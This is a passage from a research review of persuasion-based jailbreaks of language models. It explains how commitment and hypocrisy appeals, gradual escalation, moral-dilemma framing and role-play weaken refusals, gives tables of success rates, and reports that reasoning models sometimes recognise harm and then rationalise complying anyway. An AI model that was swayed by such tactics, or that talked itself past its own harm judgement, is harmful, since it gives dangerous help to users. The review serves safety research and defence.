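| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The history raised success by an average of 14 points for illegal activities but only 1 point for offensive content, where two models became more likely to refuse and success against them fell by 8 and 11 points. With 500 requests, falls that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that safety training may apply unevenly to different kinds of harm. The earlier messages also differed between the two sets, which could explain the contrast just as well. All the conversations within a set followed one outline, so a different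 outline might have produced different results.

Even the large effect on GPT-4o Mini is hard to attribute to a commitment. In the conversations about illegal activities, most of the earlier messages were harmless background questions, such as what the penalties for a crime are. A model can explain the penalties for burglary and then refuse to explain how to commit it without contradicting itself. GPT-4o Mini may have complied because it continued in a cooperative role, as Wang and colleagues would expect. The background questions may also have made the user's stated purpose more believable, in which case the model was responding to apparent evidence about the user rather than to its own earlier answers.

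### Consistency or continuation?

All these results have a simpler explanation, which doesn't assume that the model has a self-image or an aversion to contradiction. A conversation in which the assistant has answered every question so far is likely to continue with another answer, so a model trained to continue text will tend to give one.

The probabilities of a model's next reply depend only on the text of the conversation, so they are the same whether the model or someone else wrote the earlier replies. Unlike a person shown a letter forged in their name, the model has no separate memory of what it wrote.

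Weng and colleagues took escalating conversations with Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o-mini and gave them to other models as though those models had written the replies. They report success rates of 64% to 85%. Conversations built for each target worked better (on Mistral, for example, 96% versus 76% and 85% for the borrowed ones), but the attackers could adapt those conversations when the target refused, so the difference isn't evidence that a model recognises its own replies.

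Any effect of commitment on a model must come from something in the text. According to the consistency account, the assistant appears to have endorsed or chosen something that a refusal would contradict, while according to the continuation account, the effect comes from the assistant having answered similar requests earlier.

Some of the evidence favours continuation. The attack worked much less well when Weng and colleagues kept only the mild early requests before jumping to the harmful one than when they kept only the later, more harmful requests. In Freedman and Fraser's study, a single small favour made people more willing to do a much larger one, whereas the models seem to have needed earlier exchanges that closely resembled the final request. The consistency account could also explain this, since answering a nearly identical request is a stronger commitment than answering a mild one.

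An experiment with political essays suggests the opposite. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then measured its attitude towards him. Its attitude shifted towards the essay's position even when it had no choice of side, which is unusual in people. The shift was much larger when the model was given the illusion of a free choice. Dissonance research finds that people's attitudes change more, or only, when they feel responsible for the act. *Kernels of Selfhood* notes that the essay may affect later answers simply by being in the model's context, but that this explanation did not predict the effect of choice.

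The effect of choice counts against a continuation account in which only the essay matters, but it fits one in which the model also continues from the choice, which is in the text too. Someone who volunteers to praise a politician probably likes him more than someone who does it on instruction, and a model that had learned this from human writing would continue the two conversations differently. Meincke and colleagues propose a similar explanation for persuasion in general, in which models learn from many examples in their training text of people following through on commitments. If that is right, human consistency is one of the patterns the model continues, and the two accounts disagree less.

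The accounts still make different predictions about refusals. Researchers could hold the final request constant and vary what came before it:

| Earlier conversation | Prediction if consistency matters most | Prediction if continuation matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers a similar request, then calls its answer a mistake | Most of the pressure disappears | Much of it remains, because the answer is still in the text |
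| The assistant answers because the operator ordered it to | Less pressure than after a free choice | About the same pressure |
| The assistant agrees with a principle that would justify answering, but answers nothing similar | Strong pressure | Little pressure |
| The user pastes in a similar exchange from another assistant's chat | Little pressure | Some pressure, because the pattern is in the text |

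Each version would need to have the same number of messages and be run in many fresh conversations. The essay experiment resembles the second row, but it measured an attitude rather than willingness to help with something harmful. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared only the presence and absence of a history, so either account could explain their results. The first row would be the most useful for judging the hypocrisy charge, because the right response to that charge is often to withdraw the earlier answer.

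### Is the hypocrisy argument sound?

The user of the crossword chatbot might argue as follows:

1. You gave me the answer to 4 across.
2. Giving me the answer to 7 across would be no different in any way that matters.
3. So you must give me the answer to 7 across.

The first premise is a claim about the past, which the chatbot can check if the answer appears in the current conversation, but not if it was given in an earlier chat that the chatbot has no memory of. Damianakis and Psounis's example of a hypocrisy charge is of the second kind, since it appeals to something the model supposedly did last time. They treat a forged reply, inserted in the conversation as if the assistant had written it, as a separate kind of attack.

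The second premise is false if the cases differ in a relevant way. Suppose 4 across came from last week's puzzle and the newspaper has already printed the solution. Giving away that answer did no harm to the competition, so the chatbot can refuse 7 across without contradicting itself. The comparison between the coin trick and the film snowstorm failed for the same reason.

Now suppose that both clues are in this week's puzzle and both premises are true. The conclusion still doesn't follow. The second premise says only that the two answers stand or fall together. Write R(A) for "it was right to give answer A" and R(B) for "it would be right to give answer B". Then the premise gives

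R(A) if and only if R(B).

The user's argument for R(B) depends on R(A), the claim that the chatbot was right to give the answer to 4 across. The fact that it gave the answer doesn't show this, and R(A) is false because the rule against whole answers covered both clues. Since R(A) and R(B) are equivalent, the chatbot should not give the answer to 7 across either. It can say that revealing 4 across was a mistake and offer a hint for 7 across. This is as consistent as giving both answers, because it applies one standard to both clues.

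A second answer would make the competition even less fair, so the chatbot has a reason not to repeat its mistake, though the user may object that it can't take back the first answer. A refusal would protect very little if 4 across had already revealed 7 across, for instance because one was the other spelt backwards. But that argument is about the consequences of answering, and it would be just as strong if another solver had revealed the word.

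When a chatbot has treated two like cases differently, it has to decide which response was the mistake. Suppose it wrongly answers 10% of the requests it should refuse and wrongly refuses 2% of those it should answer, with independent errors. If both requests are forbidden, the chance that it answers the first and refuses the second is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If both are allowed, the chance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. When the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the odds are

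0.09 / 0.0196 ≈ 4.6

to one that the answer was the mistake. With the error rates reversed, the odds would be 4.6 to one that the refusal was the mistake. These odds also assume that the cases came up by chance. A user who is trying to get a forbidden answer will search the conversation for a slip, which makes it more likely that the earlier answer was wrong.

The user's complaint is sometimes correct. If the newspaper had printed the full solution that morning, the chatbot would have been right to give 4 across and too cautious in refusing 7 across, and the complaint would be a good reason to give 7 across too. The chatbot should therefore check whether the earlier answer was right before treating it as a precedent. Developers' published rules allow this. Damianakis and Psounis summarise documents from several developers and report that the assistant's own earlier messages rank near the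 bottom of the order of authority, with little or no power to override other instructions, although developers differ on the exact rank.

A user can escalate gradually by repeating the same argument. Suppose a chatbot is giving hints for a seven-letter crossword answer. Revealing the first letter is a fair hint, and revealing two letters is hardly different from revealing one. The user can say the same about three and two, and so on up to seven. Each comparison is plausible, but the small differences add up, and by the end the chatbot has given the whole answer. It can avoid this by considering how much of the word the user would have after the next hint, instead of comparing that hint only with the previous one.

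## Why do moral dilemmas weaken refusals?

A user can also pressure a model by making refusal look harmful. Suppose someone tells the model from the coin example that a magician has fallen ill an hour before a show at a children's hospital, and that the only stand-in can't make the coin vanish. The model would then have to choose between revealing one secret and letting thirty sick children miss the show.

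With an ordinary harmful request, a model's training to be helpful favours answering and its training to avoid harm favours refusing. In the hospital story, avoiding harm seems to favour both, because refusing would also hurt people. A rule such as "decline anything harmful" therefore no longer determines whether to answer, and the model has to compare one harm with another.

The user controls most of that comparison. Let H be the harm of answering, B the harm that an answer would prevent if the story were true, and q the probability that it is true. A model that simply minimises expected harm should answer when

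qB > H.

If one such story in a hundred is true, B must be more than a hundred times H, but a user can easily invent a story that meets this condition. The weighing is safe only if the model lowers q as the stakes rise. It has good reason to, because someone in a real emergency usually has better sources of help than a chatbot, while a manipulative user gains by making the stakes as high as possible.

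Many dilemmas are about a fictional character, which adds a gap in the reasoning. Even if the model judges that the character's friend would be right to reveal the secret, it doesn't follow that the model should reveal it to the user, because the secret is real even though the children are imaginary.

### Dispositions without deliberation

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that conflicts between norms are the most effective and stubborn route to a jailbreak. The norms he has in mind are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which developers commonly train for. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

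1. Preference training gives a model dispositions to respond to certain prompts in certain ways, but no capacity to weigh norms against each other.
2. In unfamiliar cases, the disposition to help and the disposition to avoid harm can pull in opposite directions.
3. Without a capacity to weigh them, the model follows whichever disposition the wording activates more strongly.
4. So a user who chooses the wording well can get the model to help with something harmful.

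Millière supports the first premise with evidence that preference training mainly changes the first few tokens of replies to sensitive prompts, and that a little further training can bring harmful behaviour back. This shows that refusals are easy to remove, but a real capacity can also be easy to disrupt, just as a few drinks can impair a person's judgement. The frontier models that Tennant and colleagues tested usually took account of relevant new facts, although they were sensitive to the order of considerations. This suggests that they weigh considerations unreliably, which is a weaker claim than Millière's.

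The second premise is better supported. Millière argues against the rival explanation that far-fetched stories work because models fail to detect their absurdity. He replies that a model can usually identify such a story as implausible when asked. That shows the model has the relevant knowledge, though not that it used it when it answered the request. He also points out that some successful requests are plausible. A student who asks for help practising for a debate on an offensive motion may be telling the truth, and helping the student still conflicts with avoiding hateful text.

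Meincke and colleagues' matched prompts support the third premise, since models complied more often with a sister than with a stranger who wanted the same instructions. But wording doesn't always change the outcome, as Nogueira and colleagues almost never obtained an essay denying the Holocaust. Framing probably matters most when the two dispositions are similarly strong. The premise could also be true by definition if the only evidence that one disposition was stronger is that the model acted on it. A proper test would measure the strength of both dispositions before the model replies, for instance from its activations.

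Reasoning models write out considerations before they answer, but Millière expects more of deliberation. A model should detect the conflict, judge how much each norm matters in the case, settle the conflict on principle and act on the result. He reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to several prompts that exploit norm conflicts, sometimes after raising a safety concern in its written reasoning. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happens. The rates he cites for OpenAI's o1, another early reasoning model, are mixed. On one benchmark, o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o but still failed against 28% of them. On a public testing platform, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

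Framing sways people too. A fraudster who wants confidential information may pose as a colleague with an urgent deadline, so that an employee's duty to help conflicts with the duty to protect the information. Millière notes that people are more likely to give in under time pressure, a heavy workload or emotional distress. He infers that they usually resist because they can stop and deliberate, and fail when they can't.

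This is plausible, but Millière doesn't test people and models on the same requests. Employees also have protections that have little to do with deliberation. They can call the colleague back, and they remember a suspicious call from the day before, whereas a model in a new chat usually has no record of earlier attempts. People also sometimes stick to a moral verdict when they can no longer give reasons for it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. Millière treats this as a lapse in deliberation, but it would help someone resist a clever argument for doing harm.

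Millière blames too little deliberation, but Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, think that the ability to reason about moral trade-offs is itself the weakness, because an attacker can lead that reasoning to a harmful conclusion. They could both be right if models reason well enough to follow an argument for an exception but not well enough to see what is wrong with it.

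### How often dilemmas work

To test this, Chua and colleagues had a language model place harmful requests in dilemmas that made compliance look like the lesser evil, then continue the conversation with the target. They used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and compared the results with eight other attacks:

| Target model | Dilemmas | Best of the eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 87% | 83% |
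| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 49% |
| Vicuna (13 billion) | 52% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 37% |

Moral dilemmas had an average success rate of 50%, compared with 44% for the next best attack. General ability evidently doesn't determine the success rate. It rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4o, as one might expect if better reasoners are easier to mislead, but it was lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than all three, and above 50% for Vicuna, a weak early model. The rate was highest for GLM-4-Plus, which also served as the attacker, so in that case the attacker and target were the same model.

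The ranking of the attacks depends heavily on how the researchers ran them. Weng and colleagues' gradual escalation attack had an average success rate of 30% here, compared with 94% on the same requests in their own tests, which used other models and allowed three attempts. The dilemma results also varied within the paper. A later test on 50 of the 100 requests gives a success rate of 36% for Llama 3.1 with no added defence, compared with 70% in the table. If every request had turned out as before, at least 20 of the 50 (40%) would have succeeded, because only 30 of the 100 had failed. Some requests must therefore have succeeded in the first test and failed in the later one.

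The main comparison used utilitarian dilemmas, which are about consequences. Chua and colleagues also tested dilemmas about duty, character and care for dependants on three of the models. DeepSeek-V3 complied with 76–79% of requests for every kind of dilemma. Utilitarian dilemmas were the most effective kind on Llama 3.1, with 70% compliance, but the least effective on GPT-4o, where dilemmas about care reached 61%. With 100 requests, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

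They conclude that the weakness comes from moral reasoning in general and not from one school of ethics. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't rule out that any absorbing story would have done as well. A control would need the same request, the same number of turns and an equally elaborate story with nothing morally at stake. The closest thing to a baseline comes from a separate test of three reasoning models on 100 requests from another collection:

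| Reasoning model | Request alone | Logical appeal | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 6% | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 23% | 46% |

The dilemmas clearly weakened refusals compared with the bare requests. They also worked better than the logical appeals, but the appeals came in a single message, so part of that difference may be due to the dilemmas' longer conversations.

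### Reading a refusal layer by layer

Chua and colleagues then examined the activations of two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. Each model processes text through 32 layers in sequence. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and the next layer works from that list. The model converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token.

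The researchers compared plain harmful requests with plain harmless ones, and harmful dilemmas with harmless ones. They took three kinds of measurement.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the prompt harmful if the total is high enough. Probes were trained on plain requests, one at each layer. In Mistral, they labelled nearly all the moral dilemmas harmful up to layer 8, but that share fell sharply between layers 10 and 12 and was close to zero by layer 15. At layer 15, they still detected about 90% of plain harmful requests. Llama showed a similar pattern, with a slightly earlier drop.

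The next measurement uses the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if they were the model's final activations. Chua and colleagues added up the probabilities of words that typically open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The total stayed high for plain harmful requests, but for dilemmas it rose early and then fell sharply. With dilemmas, it was low from about layer 16 to layer 30 in Llama and almost zero by layer 20 in Mistral.

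The third depends on the refusal direction. To find it at a given layer, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length one:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

A prompt's projection, h · r, measures how far its activations h lie along that direction. In a model with only two activations per token, for example, the activations might average (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (−1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference between these averages is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.8, 0.6). A prompt with activations (2, −1) then has a projection of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, on the refusal side, while one with activations (−1, 0.5) has a projection of −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, on the compliance side.

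*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that this direction affects behaviour. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that removing it from a model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful prompts, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

In the dilemma study, the researchers tracked the projection through successive rounds of successful jailbreaks. It rose and then fell in Llama's middle layers, while at layer 22 of Mistral it started on the refusal side and moved towards compliance. At the last layer of both models, the projection ended strongly on the refusal side, even though the models produced the harmful response.

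### Did the models recognise the harm?

Chua and colleagues interpret these results as a sequence in which the model detects harm, ethical reasoning suppresses the signal in the middle layers, and the signal returns too late. Their evidence is correlational because they observed the activations during successful jailbreaks but didn't change the signal in the middle layers to see whether refusals came back. The defence they propose acts on those layers, but it also trains the model on examples of dilemmas, so its success doesn't confirm the explanation.

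The early detection may have little to do with harm. Chua and colleagues report that in Mistral, detection of both harmful and harmless dilemmas later fell to near zero, which implies that the early probes had flagged the harmless ones too. They conclude that the models detect the framing but not the underlying harm. Similar classifiers they trained on early layers also did badly on four other kinds of attack, scoring 0.09–0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those trained on layers 20–24 scored 0.62–0.77.

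Linear probes have misled researchers before. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the training collections. On Llama 3.1, one of these probes detected only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent but kept the phrasing, probes on the same model still labelled about 79% of one set of these prompts malicious. Rewording the innocent prompts brought accuracy back up to 96%. The probes had learned how harmful requests tend to be worded. The dilemma study is less prone to this problem because its plain harmful and harmless requests have similar sentence structures, but a probe could still rely on alarming words.

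It is harder to explain why the signal returns at the last layer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model settles on tokens in the middle layers, before its safety mechanisms become active. But software draws each token only after the last layer, from probabilities that depend on that layer's activations. If those activations had favoured refusal in the relevant sense, the model would have refused. The projection at that layer probably reflects something else, such as the harmful subject of the conversation. The conversation also contains more harmful material by the final round, which could raise the projection whether or not the model is about to refuse.

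### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers can ask the question more directly if a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's message with activations at the last formatting marker before the reply. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the message mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the marker they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Activations seemed to reflect harm at the first point and refusal at the second. This is also relevant to the puzzling last-layer result in the dilemma study, where the researchers measured the projection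 at the end of the user's message.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the distinction causally. They asked a model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the two directions had represented the same thing, they would have had the same effect. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the activations changed the model's answer about harm.

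Zhao and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how often a successful jailbreak involves a judgement–action gap. For each kind of jailbreak, the table shows the share of successful prompts that still fell on the harmful side of their measure:

| Model | Optimised strings | Fixed templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 91% | 100% | 65% |
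| Qwen2 (7 billion) | 100% | 54% | 75% |

With optimised strings, the models nearly always complied despite an internal signal of harm. Persuasion often had the same effect, but in 25–58% of cases the prompt no longer registered as harmful at all, which is better described as a change of judgement. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because the persuasive prompts came from the method of Zeng and colleagues, which sometimes produces a more limited request than the original. The percentages also depend on the threshold between harmful and harmless, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold of zero may not be right.

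*HARC* reports a similar division between types of attack, and finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five families of models. In Llama 3.1, prompts that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts that another model had repeatedly reworded suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. This suggests that the refusal direction alone doesn't control refusals. Chua, Wu and colleagues also found that signals of harm were strong again in the first 32 tokens of the reply, even when the prompt had suppressed them. They argue that by then it is too late to change course. The model could still stop, since it generates each token separately, but once it has begun to comply, it is likely to continue.

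The best causal evidence about framing comes from role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then presented both with and without a role-play frame. Let r be the difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless requests without the frame (here not scaled to length one), and d the same difference with it. They calculated

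(d · r) / (r · r),

which is 1 if the frame leaves the difference unchanged and 0 if nothing remains of it in the original direction. If r is (4, 3) and d is (2, 1.5), for example, the score is 12.5 / 25, or 0.5.

Across three families of models, when role-play overturned a refusal, the difference remained strong at the request but weakened at the markers that introduce the reply. Where the researchers could compare the two outcomes, the difference at those markers was weaker when the model complied than when it still refused. Refusals returned when the researchers reversed selected changes that the role-play had made to the activations. In these cases, the role-play seems to have left the model's recognition of harm largely intact but interfered with its effect on the reply, which is how a judgement–action gap would appear in the activations.

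Dilemmas may work differently. In the middle layers of Llama and Mistral, harmful and harmless dilemmas became hard to tell apart. The models may have stopped recognising the harm, or they may have represented it in a way that measurements based on plain requests missed. Applying Chowdhury and colleagues' method to matched pairs of dilemmas could help settle this. A strong difference between harmful and harmless dilemmas at the request, but a weak one at the start of the reply, would point to a judgement–action gap. If the difference was small even at the request, the dilemma had probably changed the model's judgement.

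## Does step-by-step reasoning make models harder to persuade?

A model that doesn't reason step by step starts its reply right after the user's message, so its first few words tend to commit it to refusing or complying. A reasoning model can write a long chain of reasoning before it replies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing the refusal direction works less reliably on reasoning models than on ordinary chat models. Their refusals may therefore depend on more than one signal at the start of the reply.

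Step-by-step reasoning could make a model harder or easier to persuade. In the coin example, a reasoning model might write that the library books were already on the shelf when it first refused, and then keep the secret. Or it might write that the user may be a beginner who wants to learn magic, and then explain the trick for a reason the user never gave.

Both effects can occur in the same model. Let p be the share of requests with which the model complies when it doesn't reason. Suppose that reasoning leads it to refuse a share g of those requests and to comply with a share b of the others. Its compliance rate then changes by

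(1 − p)b − pg,

so reasoning makes the model safer only when p is above b / (b + g). If g is 0.4 and b is 0.1, that threshold is 0.2. Reasoning would cut compliance by 15 points on persuasive requests that succeed half the time, but raise it by 7.5 points on blunt requests that succeed 5% of the time. An experiment on one kind of request may therefore give the opposite result from an experiment on another.

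### Models persuading one another

The best comparisons test the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, which the nine-model consistency study did not do. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models try to talk one another out of correct answers. Three of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) allowed reasoning to be switched on and off.

The questions came from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. The persuader received a wrong answer with instructions to assume it was true and argue for it. The listener, which had already answered the question correctly, read the argument and answered again.

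When the persuader's message included its written reasoning, listeners adopted the wrong answer 21 percentage points more often on average. The gain came from showing the reasoning, since hidden reasoning changed persuaders' success by −8.7 points for Gemini, −2.4 for Qwen and +1.7 for Hunyuan, compared with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a false claim may have led the persuaders to include conflicting material in their arguments.

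Listeners were harder to mislead when they reasoned. Reasoning lowered the rate at which they adopted the wrong answer by an average of 3.4 percentage points when persuaders hid their own reasoning and 10.4 points when persuaders showed it. Hunyuan was also harder to persuade on matters of opinion. In one pairing, it moved 53% of the distance to the persuader's position with reasoning on and 87% with it off.

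These results support the view that reasoning protects a model against persuasion, although the protection is modest. Because every argument was misleading, reasoning may simply make models resist all arguments, including correct ones. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, so a preference for certain letters may also have affected the rates. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two positions, the rates changed but the pattern across models remained.

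Reasoning didn't always help. On a question about which animals' influenza viruses have caused most pandemics, the persuader argued for humans, because a virus has to adapt to humans before it can cause a pandemic. The listener repeated this argument in its reasoning and even noted that such viruses often start in animals, but still chose humans. The argument explained how pandemics spread, which wasn't the question, and the listener didn't check whether it was relevant.

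### Padding in place of an argument

To find out why visible reasoning persuades, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text. The persuader was Hunyuan-7B, and the listener was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that does not reason step by step.

| What accompanied the persuader's argument | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
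| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

The persuader's reasoning added 19.5 points and meaningless padding added 16. Padding contains no argument, so a listener that weighed arguments by their logic would have no reason to respond to it. If padding works nearly as well as reasoning, the success of a reasoned message is weak evidence that the listener followed the reasoning. Similarly, a long justification for a harmful request may help a jailbreak because the model accepts the justification or because the message is long. Most studies of persuasion-based jailbreaks lack a control such as padding or the worthless argument in the coin-trick experiment.

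Length and restating the conclusion seem to have separate effects. The rate was 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding, hardly above the rate with none, and 67.8% with 1,000 tokens. But with only 20 tokens that restated the conclusion, it was 62.3%. In a further test, the researchers kept the total length at 362 tokens and varied how often the conclusion appeared among the padding. The rate was about 73% with one appearance and no higher with ten.

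The listener paid some attention to content. Persuasion was less successful with another model's reasoning than with no reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to flawed or contradictory text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that reasoning and may have included doubts about the false answer it had to defend, which would make the listener's resistance reasonable.

All the arguments in this experiment also supported false conclusions, so a listener with good judgement would have rejected both the padding and the reasoning. Their similar success shows that this listener was easy to mislead, but not that it would treat a sound argument like padding. A test of that would start with wrong answers and compare padding with a valid correction. The experiment also needs repeating with a listener that reasons before it answers, because this one had to reply with a single letter and had no room to examine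 the arguments.

### The smaller effect on newer models

Meincke and colleagues provide a comparison closer to jailbreaking. Persuasion raised compliance by about 39 percentage points in their preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason step by step, but by only 16 points in their later study of three reasoning models. Compliance without persuasion was about a third in both studies, so the difference also shows up in the odds of compliance, which rose about fivefold in the preliminary study and not quite twofold in the later one.

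Reasoning may not explain the fall, because the studies differed in at least three other ways. The later study tested newer models from three companies, each with its own safety training. Only the preliminary study included the mild request to insult the user. The later study also graded partial answers separately, because its authors thought a yes-or-no grade would miss too much. Any of these differences could have made the effect smaller, and the authors mention the easier request and the smaller model as possible reasons.

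Every conversation in the later study had reasoning enabled. Running the same prompts on the same three models with reasoning off, or set as low as possible, would have shown whether reasoning reduced the effect of persuasion.

The written reasoning offers some more direct evidence. In the condition that used praise, one model wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up." Remarks like this show that reasoning can identify a tactic, and praise did have one of the smallest effects of the seven principles. But Meincke and colleagues say only that such remarks sometimes appeared, and don't report whether the models complied less often when they did. A model could recognise flattery and still comply, as it can when it recognises harm. Comparing compliance with and without such remarks would be informative, though models might be more likely to make them when already inclined to refuse.

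Persuasion still worked with reasoning enabled, so the researchers suggest that the susceptibility lies beneath explicit reasoning, in patterns that models learned from human text. That is possible, but the compliance rates would fit equally well if models considered the user's appeal in their written reasoning and accepted it there.

### Talking itself into it

Some models generate their own justifications for complying with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained to reason about mathematics, science or code, on 313 plainly harmful requests that contained no persuasion or disguise. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped.

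The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before reasoning training and to 60–95% after it. In 20–60% of those later harmful answers, depending on the model, the reasoning contained at least one rationalisation, a sentence that justified answering instead of refusing. GPT-5 was used as a judge to identify these sentences. On 250 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, 93.9% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained a rationalisation, and it flagged 93.0% of the traces that did.

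The models could usually identify the requests as harmful, but during their reasoning they came to justify answering them anyway. More than 85% of the rationalising traces also described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the requests instead of answering them, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe.

The huge rise in harmful answers can't be attributed to reasoning alone, however, because further training on harmless material can weaken refusals even in models that don't reason, and at least 40% of the harmful answers came without any rationalisation. The threshold for a harmful answer was also low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers had often trained these open models only for reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial models whose developers also train them to reason about safety.

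*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines where reasoning goes wrong when models respond to 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. It divides each model's reasoning into three stages (identifying the risk, analysing it and choosing a response). In nearly 80% of the harmful replies analysed, the model's reasoning identified the risk and then overrode that warning. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

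They sorted the overrides into three types and found similar proportions in all five models:

| How the model overrode its own judgement | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| It decided that a warning would make the answer acceptable | 57–59% |
| It reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless | 37–41% |
| It became confused by complicated or contradictory conditions | 2–5% |

More than half of these failures, those in which the model adds a warning, don't look much like persuasion. The model still classifies the answer as risky but gives it anyway, so better detection of manipulation would not help. Reinterpreting the user's purpose is closer to a persuasion-based jailbreak, except that the excuse comes from the model instead of the user. Excluding the warning cases also brings the two studies' results closer together. The other two types account for 43% of DeepSeek-R1's overrides, or about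 40% of all its harmful replies, which is within the 20–60% that Yong and Bach found with different models and requests.

Neither study measured how reasoning changes a model's response to a persuasive user. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) compared nine models with and without reasoning and found that attacks usually succeeded more often when the models reasoned, but most of those attacks did not rely on persuasion.

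### Grading the reasoning and the answer

If a model can recognise harm in its reasoning and ignore it in its answer, a test that grades only the answer misses part of what happened. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, graded both for 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two judge models scored each text from 1 to 5 on 20 kinds of harm, and the researchers called a text harmful if its highest score was at least 4. These are some of the mismatches:

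| Model | Harmful reasoning, safe answer | Safe reasoning, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |

Harmful reasoning before a safe answer is dangerous if the user can read the reasoning, but the model may still have resisted persuasion, because it considered how to help and then declined. Safe reasoning before a harmful answer is more worrying, because the reasoning gives no warning of the harm. When asked for recipes from a video game, one model reasoned about the game's setting and then gave instructions for real weapons. In six of the 15 models, safe reasoning before a harmful answer was more common than the reverse.

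The rates are shares of all prompts, most of which produced nothing harmful, so Kimi's 0.16% is about 66 of 41,000 replies. When mismatches are this rare, a few grading errors could account for many of them. A reply also counts as a mismatch if its reasoning scored 3 and its answer scored 4, although the two may be almost equally harmful. Three people checked the judges on 80 samples and agreed with the judges about as well as with one another, but so few samples are unlikely to include many mismatches.

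Reasoning is also hard to grade. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a test of 5,000 replies with separate safety labels for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. They used it to evaluate 18 safety classifiers. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

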